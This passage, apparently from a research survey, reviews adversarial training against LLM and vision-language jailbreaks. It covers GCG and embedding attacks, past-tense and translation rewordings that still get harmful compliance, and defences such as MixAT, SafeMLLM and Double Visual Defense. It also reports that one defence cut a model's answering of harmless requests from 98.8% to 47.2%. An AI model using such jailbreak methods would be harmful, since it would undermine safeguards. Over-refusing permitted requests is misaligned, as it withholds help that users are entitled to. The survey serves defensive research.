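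The approach also works on a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, where the "any attack" rate was 7.5% with MixAT and 82.5% with CAT. But the training again made the model refuse more harmless requests. It answered only 47.2% of those in XSTest, down from 98.8%.

Defenders can also use a universal perturbation, by putting the same optimised string in front of every request. *MixAT* includes two such defences on Llama 3. One reduced GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 27.5%, but the other raised it to 60.0%. With either defence, at least one attack succeeded on more than 70% of requests.

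Some attacks need no optimisation. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models still comply when a harmful request is put into the past tense or translated. Such a rewording adds no fixed string, but it is universal in a looser sense because the same rule applies to any request. The paper attributes the failure to the training data. Embedding attacks cover the neighbourhood of each training request, but a few hundred requests leave most ways of asking uncovered.

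Their remedy is a second language model that works backwards from a harmful answer to requests that could produce it. It writes 1,000 variants for each of 100 harmful behaviours, and the trainer runs embedding training on the 16 most effective. Hu and colleagues report substantially better robustness than earlier methods. They also prove that the risk on these generated requests is close to the true risk if the generator imitates real requests closely enough, but the theorem doesn't establish that it does. The 2026 work uses Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, so its results are weak evidence about much larger current systems.

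### Vision-language models

SafeMLLM, the method in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to training against a universal attack. In each iteration, it draws a new small set of harmful requests and computes a new perturbation shared by all of them. The perturbation consists of two blocks of embeddings. The block placed before the text stands in for an image, and the block placed after it stands in for an added string. SafeMLLM then updates the model to refuse all the requests despite the perturbation.

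This is essentially shared adversarial training with the whole batch in one heap. Working on embeddings avoids searching over text and repeatedly running the part of the model that processes images. Yin and colleagues tested six models against six attacks that used images, text or both, and report that SafeMLLM defended against them without making the models less useful on ordinary questions. Training never alters an actual image, so the tests with attacked images are more informative about robustness outside the training set.

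Other methods save computation by training less of the model. *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) concentrates on the projector, a small layer that passes image features to the language model.

Work on image encoders mostly concerns CLIP, a model that matches images with text and serves as the visual part of many vision-language models. TeCoA, the first adversarial fine-tuning method for CLIP, used class names as its text, while *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses detailed captions to guide the attack. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained CLIP adversarially from scratch, then used adversarial training again while teaching a vision-language model to follow instructions. They report robustness gains of about 20% on ImageNet and 30% on image captioning over the best earlier models.

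These methods train against per-input perturbations, so they should also help against universal ones, though they may reduce clean accuracy more than necessary, as with image classifiers. Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, writes that training-time defences need a lot of computation and may not generalise to all attacks. *T-VSS* (2026) cites the resources needed for retraining as a reason to defend a finished model while it is in use.

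The search found no encoder or vision-language model trained against a stored universal perturbation. SafeMLLM would be a natural place to try one because its perturbations are lists of numbers rather than text. The stored perturbation could therefore move a quarter of the way towards the result of each attack, and the next iteration could start from there instead of from a fresh perturbation.
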